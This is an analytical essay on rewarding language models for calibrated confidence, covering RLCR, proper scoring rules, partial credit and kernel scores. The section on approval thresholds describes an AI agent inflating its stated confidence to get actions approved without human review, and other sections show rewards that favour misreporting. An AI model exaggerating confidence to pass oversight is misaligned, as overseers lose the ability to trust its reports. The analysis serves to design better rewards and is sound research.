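A grader that accepts only one year as an answer can also reward the model for accurately stating its confidence in that year. Under exact-match grading, the model then scores best by reporting its most probable answer and its honest confidence in it. When near misses also earn credit, the best report depends on what the confidence refers to and how the grader scores it.

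### Why it works with exact match

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and the grader subtracts the Brier penalty from the exact-match reward. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

If the model gives its answer a probability of *p*, the expected reward is

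*p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

If the model states its confidence honestly, the last term is zero for any answer, and the average reward is *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer it finds most probable. In the first year example, "1912, 40%" earns 0.16 on average and "1921, 35%" earns about 0.12.

On its own, the Brier penalty would give a model a reason to choose an answer that is certain to be wrong, because stating that answer with 0% confidence incurs no penalty. When Damani and colleagues took a model that had already learned to answer and trained it on the penalty alone, it collapsed to empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. The exact-match term is just large enough to prevent this, because as *p* rises, it grows at a rate of exactly 1, while the expected penalty *p*(1 − *p*) grows at a rate of 1 − 2*p*, which is never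 more than 1.

Log loss is also strictly proper, but it fails here. Its penalty is −ln *q* for a correct answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so with an honest confidence the expected reward is

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

This is 0 at *p* = 0, falls to −0.31 at about *p* = 0.27, and doesn't return to 0 until *p* is about 0.65. A model that is 40% sure of 1912 therefore expects −0.27 if it gives that answer with 40% confidence, and 0 if it names an absurd year with 0% confidence. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 5 limits the problem to answers with less than about a 2% chance of being right. No finite reward removes the problem, because the expected log loss rises too steeply near *p* = 0.

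The effect appeared when a model was trained on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to guess the next draw, but it could answer −1 with 0% confidence when very unsure. With log loss it learned to answer −1 nearly every time, while with the Brier penalty it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with log loss did not collapse into giving worthless answers and got 59.5% right. Damani and colleagues think the difference depends on the data and the size of the model. Another possible reason is that the game's prompt offered −1 as an answer, so the model was sure to try it.

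The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The usual measure of calibration, calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Training on exact match alone gave a calibration error of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%, while RLCR gave 0.03 and 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.46 with exact match alone and 0.21 with RLCR, so much of the improvement didn't carry over.

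The exact-match model was never trained to state a confidence, so it is a weak baseline. A separate classifier trained to predict whether that model's answers were right reached a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. RLCR is modestly better than the classifier, though it needs only one model.

A model's stated confidences can be well calibrated without forming one coherent belief. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence stated for each different answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but were often higher on unfamiliar questions.

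### Confidence in being exactly right

Now suppose that the answer earns partial credit *s*, while the confidence still refers to being exactly right. The reward is *s* − (*q* − *c*)². Split the expected credit into *p*, the chance of being right, and *n*, the credit expected from near misses. With an honest confidence, the expected reward is

*p* + *n* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *n* + *p*².

The penalty leaves near-miss credit unchanged but reduces the expected reward for being right from *p* to *p*². In the second year example, where 1920 and 1924 are equally likely and a near miss earns 0.6, the answer "1922, 0%" earns 0.60 and "1920, 50%" earns 0.25. Without the confidence statement, the same two years earned 0.60 and 0.50. The calibration penalty therefore strengthens the incentive to give the compromise answer, which now exists whenever near-miss credit is above 0.25.

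In the first example about a year, partial credit alone favoured 1921, which the model thought might be right. With the penalty, the best answer is 1920 or 1923, even though the model has ruled out both. Each is within two years of both 1921 and 1922, so reporting either with 0% confidence earns 0.30, compared with 0.25 for "1921, 35%" and 0.16 for "1912, 40%".

All these confidences are honest. A user who reads "1922, 0%" learns that the answer is wrong, but not that 1920 and 1924 are the real candidates. If the product shows only the answer, the user gets 1922 with no warning. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because with a weight of λ, 1920 earns 0.50 − 0.25λ and 1922 still earns 0.60.

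### Confidence in the credit

A designer might instead ask how much credit the model expects, and set the penalty to (*q* − *s*)². The best *q* is then the expected credit, *m*, and the expected reward is

*m* − Var(*s*),

where Var(*s*) is the variance of the credit. Under exact match the variance is *m*(1 − *m*), so this is *m*² and the ranking of answers stays the same. Under partial credit, two answers can have similar expected credit and very different variances, and a safe, middling answer has the advantage.

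Suppose that the model gives 1920 a probability of 0.6 and 1924 a probability of 0.4, and that a near miss earns 0.5. The answer 1922 is a near miss either way, so its credit is always 0.50. Under partial credit alone, the honest answer, 1920, has a higher expected reward of 0.60. The penalty lowers this to 0.36, because the credit for 1920 is either 1 or 0, but it leaves 1922 at 0.50. The confidence reward therefore gives the model a reason to misreport that partial credit alone would not. In a choice like this one, the model must be more than about 71% sure of 1920 for the honest answer to have the higher expected reward, since that reward is *p*² and has to exceed 0.5.

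The source of the trouble is easy to isolate by expanding the penalty:

−(*q* − *s*)² = 2*qs* − *q*² − *s*².

The term *s*² doesn't contain *q*, so it does nothing to make the confidence honest. It only affects which answer is best. Dropping it gives the reward *s* + 2*qs* − *q*², whose expected value is

*m* + *m*² − (*q* − *m*)².

With an honest *q*, the expected reward is *m* + *m*², which rises with *m*, so the answers rank as they did under partial credit alone. The table gives the expected reward for each answer with its best confidence. "Even split" is the second year example, with a near-miss credit of 0.6. "60–40" is the case just described, with a credit of 0.5.

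| Reward | Even split: 1920 | Even split: 1922 | 60–40: 1920 | 60–40: 1922 | Confidence stated with 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | none |
| *s* − (*q* − *c*)² | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0% |
| *s* − (*q* − *s*)² | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 60% or 50% |
| *s* + 2*qs* − *q*² | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 60% or 50% |

If the reward keeps the original ranking, 1922 still has the highest expected reward under the even split, so the fault remains. The stated confidence is now misleading too. Most people would read "1922, 60%" as a 60% chance that the building opened in 1922, but the model gives that no chance. The 60% is accurate only as a measure of expected credit, and a user who doesn't know the grading rule would be better off with "1922, 0%".

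None of the training runs described in this section combined a stated confidence with near-miss credit, so the calculations show what these rewards favour, but not whether trained models would behave that way.

### Which questions leave the answer alone

A different reward might elicit an honest probability of being exactly right without changing the choice of answer. Pęski and Stewart (2026) work out when this is possible in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*. In their model, a person chooses an action whose payoff depends on an unknown truth, then reports the expected value of some quantity connected with that choice. They ask whether any reward can make the honest report uniquely best while leaving the best actions unchanged, whatever the person believes.

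They had experiments on people in mind, where such distortions are easy to create by accident. One well-known study paid people for an arithmetic task only if they came first in a group of four, and paid a bonus for correctly guessing their own rank. Someone unlikely to come first could do badly on purpose and guess last place to earn the bonus.

Their argument concerns beliefs at which two answers tie. We can use the rule from the first example about years, which gives half credit for near misses, and add 1950 as a fourth possible year.

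| | 1912 | 1921 | 1922 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Belief B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Under both A and B, 1912 and 1921 have an expected credit of 0.40 and every other year has less. A reward that adds a term for confidence without distorting the choice of year must keep the two tied, so "1912, 40%" has to be a best report under both beliefs. The expected reward of a fixed report is linear in the probabilities, so under the belief halfway between A and B, "1912, 40%" earns exactly the average of the best rewards under A and B. The two years are still tied under this belief, so the honest report about 1921, which is now "1921, 32.5%", must earn the same. But that report is dishonest under both A and B, so it earns less than the best reward under each, and less than their average under the halfway belief. Therefore, no confidence term can reward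 honest reports the most without distorting the choice of year.

Pęski and Stewart call two actions adjacent if some belief makes those two, and no others, the best choices. They prove that a question can be rewarded without distortion only if it is *aligned* with the payoff on every adjacent pair. Write *u*(*a*) for the payoff of action *a* and *X*(*a*) for the quantity in the question, both of which depend on the truth. Alignment means that

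*X*(*a*) = κ(*a*) + γ(*a*)[*u*(*a*) + *d*],

where *d* depends only on the truth, and κ(*a*) and γ(*a*) are numbers that may differ between actions, with γ(*a*) never zero. The question must therefore ask for the expected payoff, up to rescaling and an adjustment that is the same for all actions. Questions that don't depend on the action, such as "How likely is it that the building opened before 1915?", also count as aligned. Alignment across all the actions is always sufficient.

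Whether alignment across the whole set of actions is also necessary depends on the adjacency graph, which has a point for each action and a line between each adjacent pair. In a multiple-choice question with a reward for the right answer, a belief split between any two answers makes them the only best choices, so every pair is adjacent. The graph then has many loops, and the numbers that align one pair must agree with those for the other pairs around each loop. Pęski and Stewart prove that, with at least four actions and a mild condition on the payoffs, only questions aligned across the whole set can be rewarded.

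When someone must name a number and is penalized by the square of the error, only neighbouring numbers can tie in this way. The graph is a line with no loops, so the question only needs to be aligned on each neighbouring pair, possibly with different numbers for each pair. The same is true of a multiple-choice question with an "I don't know" option worth at least half as much as a correct answer, because each answer is then adjacent only to "I don't know".

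Pęski and Stewart show that when guesses are scored by squared error and there are at least five possible values, no payment can elicit an honest report of how likely the guess is to fall within a given distance of the truth. Moving from one guess to the next changes the squared error by a different amount for each true value. Whether each of the two guesses falls within that distance is a yes-or-no question, so the two answers together can distinguish at most four cases, too few to match all those amounts.

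These results explain the rewards above:

- Under exact match, the chance of being right is the expected payoff, so RLCR asks an aligned question.
- Under near-miss credit, the chance of being exactly right isn't aligned. Pęski and Stewart give an example with half credit for a neighbouring answer, where every pair remains adjacent and no payment can elicit it without distortion.
- Expected credit is aligned, but the squared-gap penalty is the wrong way to pay for it, because its value to an honest reporter doesn't always rise with expected credit.

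The payment they use for aligned questions does always rise. It is a standard method from economics. The grader draws a random number *z* between 0 and 1. If the stated *q* is at least *z*, the reporter wins a prize with probability *s*, and otherwise with probability *z*. Averaged over *z*, the chance of winning is

*qs* + (1 − *q*²)/2,

which is half of 2*qs* − *q*², plus a constant. The last reward in the table is therefore an instance of their construction.

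"Without distortion" means without changing what the original payoff favours. If partial credit favours answering 1922, a payment that meets this condition preserves the incentive to misreport. Pęski and Stewart recommend asking about expected regret, the payoff of the best action in hindsight minus that of the chosen action, because it is aligned in every problem. Here the right year always earns 1, so the expected regret is 1 − *m* and gives no more information about correctness than expected credit does.

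A further theorem covers tests that add up points for several questions, as additive rubrics do. A reward can elicit someone's expected score on such a test, but not their chance of reaching a given score. For example, a test might ask the same four-option question four times and also reward someone for being confident of getting at least one point. Giving a different answer each time guarantees a point and so justifies full confidence, but repeating the most probable answer has the higher expected score. Asking whether every part is right would create a similar conflict for a rubric with at least three separately scored parts.

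### When the stated confidence brings its own benefit

In all these cases, the benefit that conflicts with honesty comes from the answer. Honesty can also conflict with a benefit from stating high confidence, for example when an AI system is allowed to act without human review if it states at least 70%. Two papers from overlapping groups at the University of Oulu analyse this second conflict.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an agent that believes its action will succeed with probability *p* and states *r*. It earns a strictly proper score for accuracy, with weight β, and a benefit *h*(*r*) with weight γ. With the Brier score it maximises

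−β(*r* − *p*)² + γ*h*(*r*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *r* = *p* + γ*h*′(*r*)/(2β). The stated confidence *r* exceeds *p* by an amount proportional to the slope of the benefit, *h*′(*r*), and to the benefit's weight relative to accuracy, γ/β. For small γ, the loss in accuracy score grows with the square of γ, so a slight exaggeration lowers that score very little.

Lovén and Tarkoma's theorem assumes that the score is smooth and curved around the honest report. It also assumes that, for a non-negligible share of beliefs, the honest report doesn't already earn the largest benefit and a slightly different report would change the benefit. Under these assumptions, honest reporting is not optimal for those beliefs. They credit the core of this result to earlier work by Craig Boutilier. Their own contribution is that an overseer creates the conflict by choosing a good approval rule.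 To approve only actions that are likely enough to succeed, the overseer needs a rule that changes sharply with the report, and such a rule rewards exaggeration.

The overseer can predict the exaggeration, though, and set the bar to allow for it. Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 in units of the Brier penalty. An agent that believes its action has a 40% chance of success loses (*r* − 0.4)² by stating *r* instead, and this loss reaches 0.09 at *r* = 0.7. If the overseer sets the bar at 70%, every agent with a belief between 40% and 70% states 70% and gets approval, while every agent below 40% would lose more by stating 70% than approval is worth. The overseer therefore approves the actions it wanted to approve, even though many of the stated confidences are false.

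This solution requires the overseer to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. It also fails if approval is worth more than 0.36, because an agent that is 40% confident would then claim to be 100% confident. And it doesn't help people who use the number for another purpose, such as a clinician reading a risk score.

Lovén and Tarkoma list several possible solutions. Making the benefit the same for every report restores honesty, but the overseer then can't use the report to decide anything. An outside mechanism could block false reports, but Lovén and Tarkoma assume that one exists. Comparing many agents would reveal a suspicious cluster at exactly 70%, but detection alone doesn't change what each agent gains.

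In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) also let the agent choose its action. They prove that if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the approval threshold, the agent can't always do all three of the following: choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success, and get approval. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the rule refuses an action when the agent honestly reports a chance below the threshold.

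The more informative part is the condition for lying. With a sharp threshold *t*, the agent inflates its report when

*w*_A*R* > *w*_C(*t* − *p*)²,

where *R* is the reward for the task and *w*_A and *w*_C are the weights on autonomy and calibration. Detecting an inflation of Δ takes a number of observations proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the exaggeration makes it four times as costly to find. In an experiment with 540 configurations, Lovén and colleagues selected the best of several sampled outputs, and the results supported all five of their hypotheses. Selection of this kind can show which outputs the combined reward favours, but not what a model would learn from it.

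They also point out that calibration on average is a weak standard. A model that gives its overall success rate as its confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated in that sense, but its confidence carries no information about the particular task. Their theorem therefore requires the stated probability to match the agent's own chance of success on each task.

They propose two ways to avoid this problem. One is to hand tasks below the threshold to a competent delegate and enforce honest reporting from outside. The other is to have a separate critic state the confidence, and to train that critic only for accuracy. The critic needs the same information as the agent, and the share of tasks it wrongly approves grows in proportion to the noise in its estimates.

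Partial credit depends on the answer and not on the stated confidence, so it isn't the kind of benefit these papers study, and their theorems don't apply to the year examples. The separate critic still helps there. If the penalty for a poor confidence statement doesn't affect the part of the system that picks the year, 1922 leads 1920 by 0.60 to 0.50, as with partial credit alone, instead of by 0.60 to 0.25. Damani and colleagues tested a similar separation under exact match by applying the calibration reward only to the text that discusses and states the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the calibration error was 0.08, somewhat worse than RLCR's 0.03.

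### Two changes to the calibration reward

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that use a search engine. Such agents tend to be overconfident. In a pilot study on one set of factual questions, average confidence in wrong answers was 0.88 without tools and 0.95 after reinforcement learning with search. With a tool for running code, average confidence in wrong answers to competition mathematics fell from 0.97 to 0.87.

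Under RLCR, a correct answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0, and so does a wrong one. This has been called a "safe failure" loophole. The expected reward, *p*², is still higher for the more probable answer, so the loophole doesn't give an agent an incentive to answer wrongly. But *p*² is almost flat near zero. Raising the chance of being right from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01, so an agent facing hard questions has little reason to try.

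Xuan and colleagues' margin-separated reward gives 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − *q*)²] for a correct answer and −β₂*q*² for a wrong one, so a correct answer always gets at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. With both weights at 1, a model that reports its confidence honestly has an expected reward of *p* + *p*², and the same improvement from 0% to 10% adds 0.11. They report calibration errors up to 68% lower than the baselines', with competitive accuracy.

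With equal weights of 1, this reward is *s* + 2*qs* − *q*² for an answer that is simply right or wrong, so it extends naturally to partial credit. Unequal weights make the confidence dishonest. The best confidence is

*q* = β₁*p* / [β₁*p* + β₂(1 − *p*)],

so if false confidence costs twice as much as justified confidence earns, a model that is 50% sure should state 33%.

The second change addresses the wording of answers. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with RLCR stated different confidences for differently worded versions of the same answer. Their reward doesn't use stated confidence. Instead, the model answers each question eight times, and a judge decides which answers agree. A correct answer earns the share of the other answers that agree with it, and a wrong answer earns the share that disagree. The grader adds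 this to the ordinary reward for correctness, with a weight that increases during training. A user can then estimate the model's confidence by sampling several answers. The estimate is 1 if they all agree and 1/*k* if they split evenly among *k* meanings.

The correctness reward is necessary for much the same reason as in RLCR. If nearly every answer is wrong, the agreement reward is highest when all the answers differ, and nothing in it pushes the model towards a right one. With both terms, the average calibration error over four sets of questions was lower than RLCR's for all three models:

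| Model | RLCR | Semantic-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.163 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.199 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.184 | 0.130 |

On HotpotQA, the models were between about one and four percentage points less accurate than models trained on correctness alone.

The estimated confidence can misstate the model's belief on a single question even if calibration improves across many questions. Suppose the model gives 1920 a probability of 0.6 and 1924 a probability of 0.4, and considers no other year. The agreement reward is paid when another sample agrees with a correct answer or disagrees with a wrong one. With only two candidates, the other sample is correct in both cases. The agreement reward is therefore the share of the other samples that are correct, which doesn't depend on the answer being scored. Only the correctness reward depends on which year the model gives, and it favours giving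 1920 every time. The estimated confidence would then be 100% for an answer the model thinks is 60% likely.

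## Rewarding closeness when the model reports a whole distribution

When a model reports a single answer, no reward scheme can score some wrong answers higher than others and still always make the most probable answer the best one to report. When the model reports a probability for every candidate answer, the grader can give credit for probability placed near the right answer. Honest reporting can still earn the highest expected reward, depending on how the grader calculates that credit.

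### Paying for average similarity

The obvious method is to average the near-miss credit. Suppose the model states a probability P(*x*) for each answer *x*, and *s*(*x*, *y*) is the credit for answering *x* when *y* is true. The grader pays Σ P(*x*)*s*(*x*, *y*). If *m*(*x*) is the credit the model expects from giving *x* as a bare answer, its expected reward is

Σ P(*x*)*m*(*x*).

This is a weighted average of the *m*(*x*), so it can't exceed the largest of them. The best report puts all the probability on the answer with the highest expected credit. In the first year example, the honest report (0.40, 0.35 and 0.25) earns 0.4325 on average, while claiming to be certain of 1921 earns 0.475. So the model still has a reason to misreport its answer, and now it also has a reason to claim certainty it doesn't have.

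Removing the near-miss credit doesn't help. The reward is then the probability stated for the true answer, which statisticians call the linear score, and claiming certainty in 1912 has an expected reward of 0.40, against 0.345 for honesty. Gneiting and Raftery show the same problem for a forecaster whose belief is a standard bell curve. An honest report scores about 0.28 on average, while a narrow spike at the centre scores almost 0.40. They also reject a score that meteorologists had proposed, which is the probability a forecast gives to values near the observed one.

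The formula also applies to a model that samples its answers. P(*x*) is then the share of attempts in which the model answers *x*, so the reward again favours giving the same answer every time. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among options, makes this point about a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong: "such a reward trains the answer, not the probability".

### The number of planets

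Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, illustrates the temptation to misreport with an example. Someone's evidence supports a probability of 0.9 that the solar system has eight planets and 0.1 that it has one, and rules out every other number. She reasons that there are probably eight, and that if so, she would be closer to the truth with her remaining 0.1 on seven than on one. She is therefore tempted to move it to seven, even though her evidence rules out seven.

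A score can reward her for being closer without giving her a reason to move it. On a scale from one to eight, let F(*m*) be the stated probability that there are at most *m* planets, and let *o*(*m*) be 1 if there really are at most *m* and 0 otherwise. The ranked probability score is the penalty

Σ [F(*m*) − *o*(*m*)]², for *m* from 1 to 7.

If there are eight planets, every *o*(*m*) is 0. If the model puts a probability of 0.1 on one planet, all seven values of F(*m*) are 0.1, so the penalty is 7 × 0.01 = 0.07. If it puts that 0.1 on seven planets instead, only F(7) is 0.1 and the others are 0, so the penalty is 0.01.

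| Report | Penalty if eight is true (0.9) | Penalty if one is true (0.1) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on eight, 0.1 on one (honest) | 0.07 | 5.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 on eight, 0.1 on seven | 0.01 | 6.81 | 0.69 |
| Certain of eight | 0 | 7 | 0.70 |

If eight is true, the report that favours seven over one gets a smaller penalty because seven is closer to eight. But she can't be sure that eight is true, and the extra penalty if there is only one planet outweighs the gain. The ordinary Brier score would give the first two reports the same penalty of 0.02 if eight were true, because it ignores how close a wrong answer is to the right one.

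An honest report has the lowest expected penalty because each term is a Brier penalty for a yes-or-no question, "Are there at most *m* planets?", and an honest probability minimises the expected value of each term. This requires squaring the gaps, because the sum of the plain gaps |F(*m*) − *o*(*m*)| equals the average distance between the report and the truth, which has the same flaw as rewarding average similarity. Without the squares, the three expected penalties would be 1.26, 0.78 and 0.70, so she would do best to claim certainty.

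For quantities on a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum, which gives the continuous ranked probability score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call it the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued variables. Its penalties are in the same unit as the quantity. In the first year example, the honest report has an expected penalty of 2.35 years, and reporting 1921 with certainty has one of 3.85 years.

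Gneiting and Raftery note that not everyone wants a score that rewards closeness. The statistician José Bernardo argued that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability given to a small interval around the true value, while atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that are sensitive to distance. The choice matters because real forecasts are imperfect. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores all rank the true distribution first but can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data.

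### Subtracting the similarity between two draws

The same idea works for answers that have no natural order. Let *k*(*x*, *y*) be a similarity that doesn't depend on which of the two texts comes first. The kernel score is the reward

Σ P(*x*)*k*(*x*, *y*) − ½ Σ Σ P(*x*)P(*x*′)*k*(*x*, *x*′).

The first part is the average similarity to the truth, as before. The second subtracts half the average similarity between two independent draws from the report, so concentrating the report on one answer now has a cost. If the model's belief is Q, the expected reward is

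½ Σ Σ Q(*x*)Q(*x*′)*k*(*x*, *x*′) − ½*D*,

where *D* = Σ Σ [P(*x*) − Q(*x*)][P(*x*′) − Q(*x*′)]*k*(*x*, *x*′).

Only *D* depends on the report, and it is zero when the report is honest. So an honest report is optimal if *D* is never negative, and it is the only optimal one if *D* is positive whenever P differs from Q. A similarity measure *k* is positive definite if Σ Σ *c*(*x*)*c*(*x*′)*k*(*x*, *x*′) is never negative, whatever number *c*(*x*) we assign to each answer *x*. Positive definiteness makes the score proper, but the condition only has to hold for numbers that add up to zero, as the differences between two distributions do.

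If the similarity is exact match, this score is the Brier score in another form. Using minus the distance as the similarity gives the energy score, whose one-dimensional case is the continuous ranked probability score. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) lists all three as kernel scores and notes that the logarithmic score isn't one. For the two equally likely cities 1,000 km apart, the energy penalty averages 250 km for the honest report and 500 km for a report that is certain of either city or of the midpoint.

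Gneiting and Raftery allow the distance to be raised to any power between 0 and 2. When the power is exactly 2, the penalty reduces to the squared error of the report's mean. An honest report still minimizes the expected penalty, but so does any other report with the same mean.

The credit rule from the second year example fails the condition. It gives 1 for the exact year and 0.6 for any other year within two years. Suppose the model believes the probabilities are 1/6 for 1921, 1/2 for 1922 and 1/3 for 1925. With this credit as the similarity, the honest report scores 0.244 on average. A report of 1/3 for 1920, 1/2 for 1923 and 1/6 for 1924 scores 0.272, although the model has ruled out all three. Subtracting half the similarity between draws therefore doesn't make every form of partial credit safe.

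The problem goes away if a miss of one year earns 2/3 and a miss of two years earns 1/3, so that credit falls steadily with distance instead of staying flat and then dropping to zero. This works because the credit is then the share of three-year windows containing one year that also contain the other, and similarities that count shared features in this way are always positive definite.

### Whether embeddings and BLEU qualify

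The cosine between two embeddings passes this test. It is a dot product, so *D* is the squared length of the difference between the report's average vector and the belief's, which can't be negative. In the earlier example, where the answers had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the last two had a cosine of 0.8, the honest report earns an average of 0.24, while reporting certainty in one of the two similar answers earns an average of 0.04.

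But the score is proper without being strictly proper when different beliefs can have the same average vector. For example, if four answers have vectors of equal length pointing north, south, east and west, an even split between north and south averages to zero, and so does an even split between east and west. Both reports therefore get the same score, whichever answer is correct. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, but there are also far more possible answers, so different beliefs can still have the same average.

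*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) links strictness to whether each distribution has its own average. *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules* (2025) calls similarities with that property "characteristic". One example is a bell-shaped function of the distance between two embeddings, provided that different answers never have identical embeddings. Another repair is to mix the cosine score with the Brier score. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) proves in a lemma that a weighted average of a proper score and a strictly proper one is strictly proper, as long as the strictly proper one has some weight.

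Only some measures of shared wording are positive definite. ROUGE-1 F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts, is one of them. The number of shared words is a positive definite similarity. So is 1/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the texts, because it is the integral of *e*^(−*ta*)*e*^(−*tb*) over positive *t*. The product of two positive definite similarities is also positive definite. ROUGE-1 F1 isn't strict, though, because it treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as identical.

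BLEU fails, as a ten-word sentence shows. Suppose the model assigns probability 1/2 to the reference being "The patient has viral pneumonia so rest should help soon" and 1/2 to the same sentence with "bacterial" and "antibiotics" in place of "viral" and "rest". It then assigns zero probability to the versions that pair "viral" with "antibiotics" or "bacterial" with "rest". With the add-one smoothing described earlier, two versions that differ in one of these words have a BLEU of 0.70, and two that differ in both have 0.38. The table gives the model's expected kernel score for reporting an even split between the two versions it considers possible, and for reporting an even split between the two it has ruled out.

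| Similarity measure | Honest report | Pairings the model has ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.250 | −0.250 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| BLEU | 0.345 | 0.357 |

Under ROUGE-1 F1 the two reports tie because they contain the same words equally often. Under BLEU the false report scores better, because a second changed word breaks so many of the remaining word sequences that the model gains by reporting sentences one word away from each possible reference.

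Swapping the output and the reference can also change the BLEU score. For example, "the drug is safe" scores 0.55 against "the drug is not safe", but 0.54 the other way round. This asymmetry alone distorts the report only slightly. A model that is 80% sure of "not safe" would do best to report 79.3%. Averaging the two directions would remove this distortion, but not the one in the table, where all the sentences have the same length.

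### Training on these scores

A language model can't list a probability for every possible sentence, but a grader can estimate a kernel score from samples. It draws several answers from the model and takes their average similarity to the truth, minus half the average similarity between different draws. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* uses the distance version of this estimate. If the grader also compares each draw with itself, it overstates how similar the draws are by a fixed amount and gives too little weight to the similarity between different draws. With four draws and exact match, a model that is 80% sure of one of two answers would then score best by giving that answer 90% of the time.

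*SanSi* trains on the Brier score in a way that fits ordinary reinforcement learning. It subtracts from each sampled option's reward the probability that the model gave that option. A correct answer then earns more if the model thought it unlikely, and a wrong one costs more if the model thought it likely. To see why this works, let *d*(*x*) be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The average update to the model follows the gradient

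Σ [*d*(*x*) − P(*x*)] ∇P(*x*) = −∇ ½ Σ [P(*x*) − *d*(*x*)]²,

which lowers the Brier penalty. The same calculation extends to near misses. If the grader pays each sampled answer its similarity to the truth, minus its average similarity to the model's other answers, the update follows the gradient of the kernel score.

In three runs, *SanSi*'s reinforcement learning reached accuracies of 71.6% to 71.7%, against 71.3% to 72.6% for supervised training. Its calibration error was lower in every run: 0.093 against 0.099 in the first, 0.071 against 0.100 in the second and 0.064 against 0.079 in the third. These results show that a proper score is practical as a reward. But supervised training is a strong baseline without the flaw of a plain 1-or-0 reward, so the comparison doesn't measure how much calibration the subtraction preserved.

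For numerical questions, *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) treats a group of attempts as one forecast and scores it with the continuous ranked probability score. Each attempt's credit is the change in the group's score when the grader leaves that attempt out. Suppose the attempts are 3, 4 and 8 and the truth is 6. Absolute error would give 4 and 8 equal credit, but this method gives 8 much more because it is the only attempt above the truth.

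Other projects use proper scores to train the text generator itself. According to *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026), Shao and colleagues applied the Brier score one token at a time, which avoids scoring whole sentences. This per-token score gives no credit for a similar token. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) trains its model with the energy score, which does use distance, because the model predicts continuous vectors, for which the usual likelihood is intractable. The distance is between vectors that encode text, so the method doesn't directly address questions with competing answers.

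The part of the score that encourages variety is useful only alongside the part that compares the draws with the truth. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which trained models to sample from the distributions they state, tried rewarding diversity alone. It measured the gap between the samples and the target by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. On the training targets, the median excess distance rose from 0.477 for the untrained model to 0.663 after training with this reward.

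A model trained perfectly on a kernel score would answer at random, giving each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. In the first example about years, it would answer 1912 in 40% of its attempts and 1922 in 25%. Together, the answers report its beliefs honestly, but a user who asks once gets only one of them, which often isn't the model's best guess.

### Oddie's argument that accuracy can't include closeness

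The planets example comes from a dispute among philosophers over whether a proper score can value closeness to the truth. Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, argued that it can't. He compared two research programmes. In one, which began with Karl Popper, philosophers try to define when one false theory is nearer the truth than another. In the other, they score people's probabilities and use proper scores to argue that beliefs ought to obey the laws of probability. That argument assumes that proper scores measure accuracy, which is false if closeness is part of accuracy and proper scores can't capture it.

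A score that counts every proposition equally doesn't reward closeness. The philosopher James Joyce suggested that Kepler, who wrongly thought the Earth's orbit was exactly elliptical, was right about many more things than Copernicus, who thought it was circular. Oddie tests whether being closer to the truth means being right about more propositions, using tomorrow's weather, which can be hot or not and rainy or not. There are four complete answers and fifteen propositions that group them in different ways, such as "it is hot" or "it is hot if and only if it is rainy". Suppose it will be hot and rainy. Someone certain that it will be hot and dry is wrong about eight of the fifteen. Someone certain that it will be cool and dry is also wrong about eight, despite getting both the temperature and the rain wrong. To reward closeness, the score must therefore give some propositions more weight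 than others.

Oddie then argues that no choice of weights will work. He requires a condition he calls Proximity. Under this condition, someone who spreads her belief over several answers can't become less accurate by moving all of it to whichever of them is closest to the truth.

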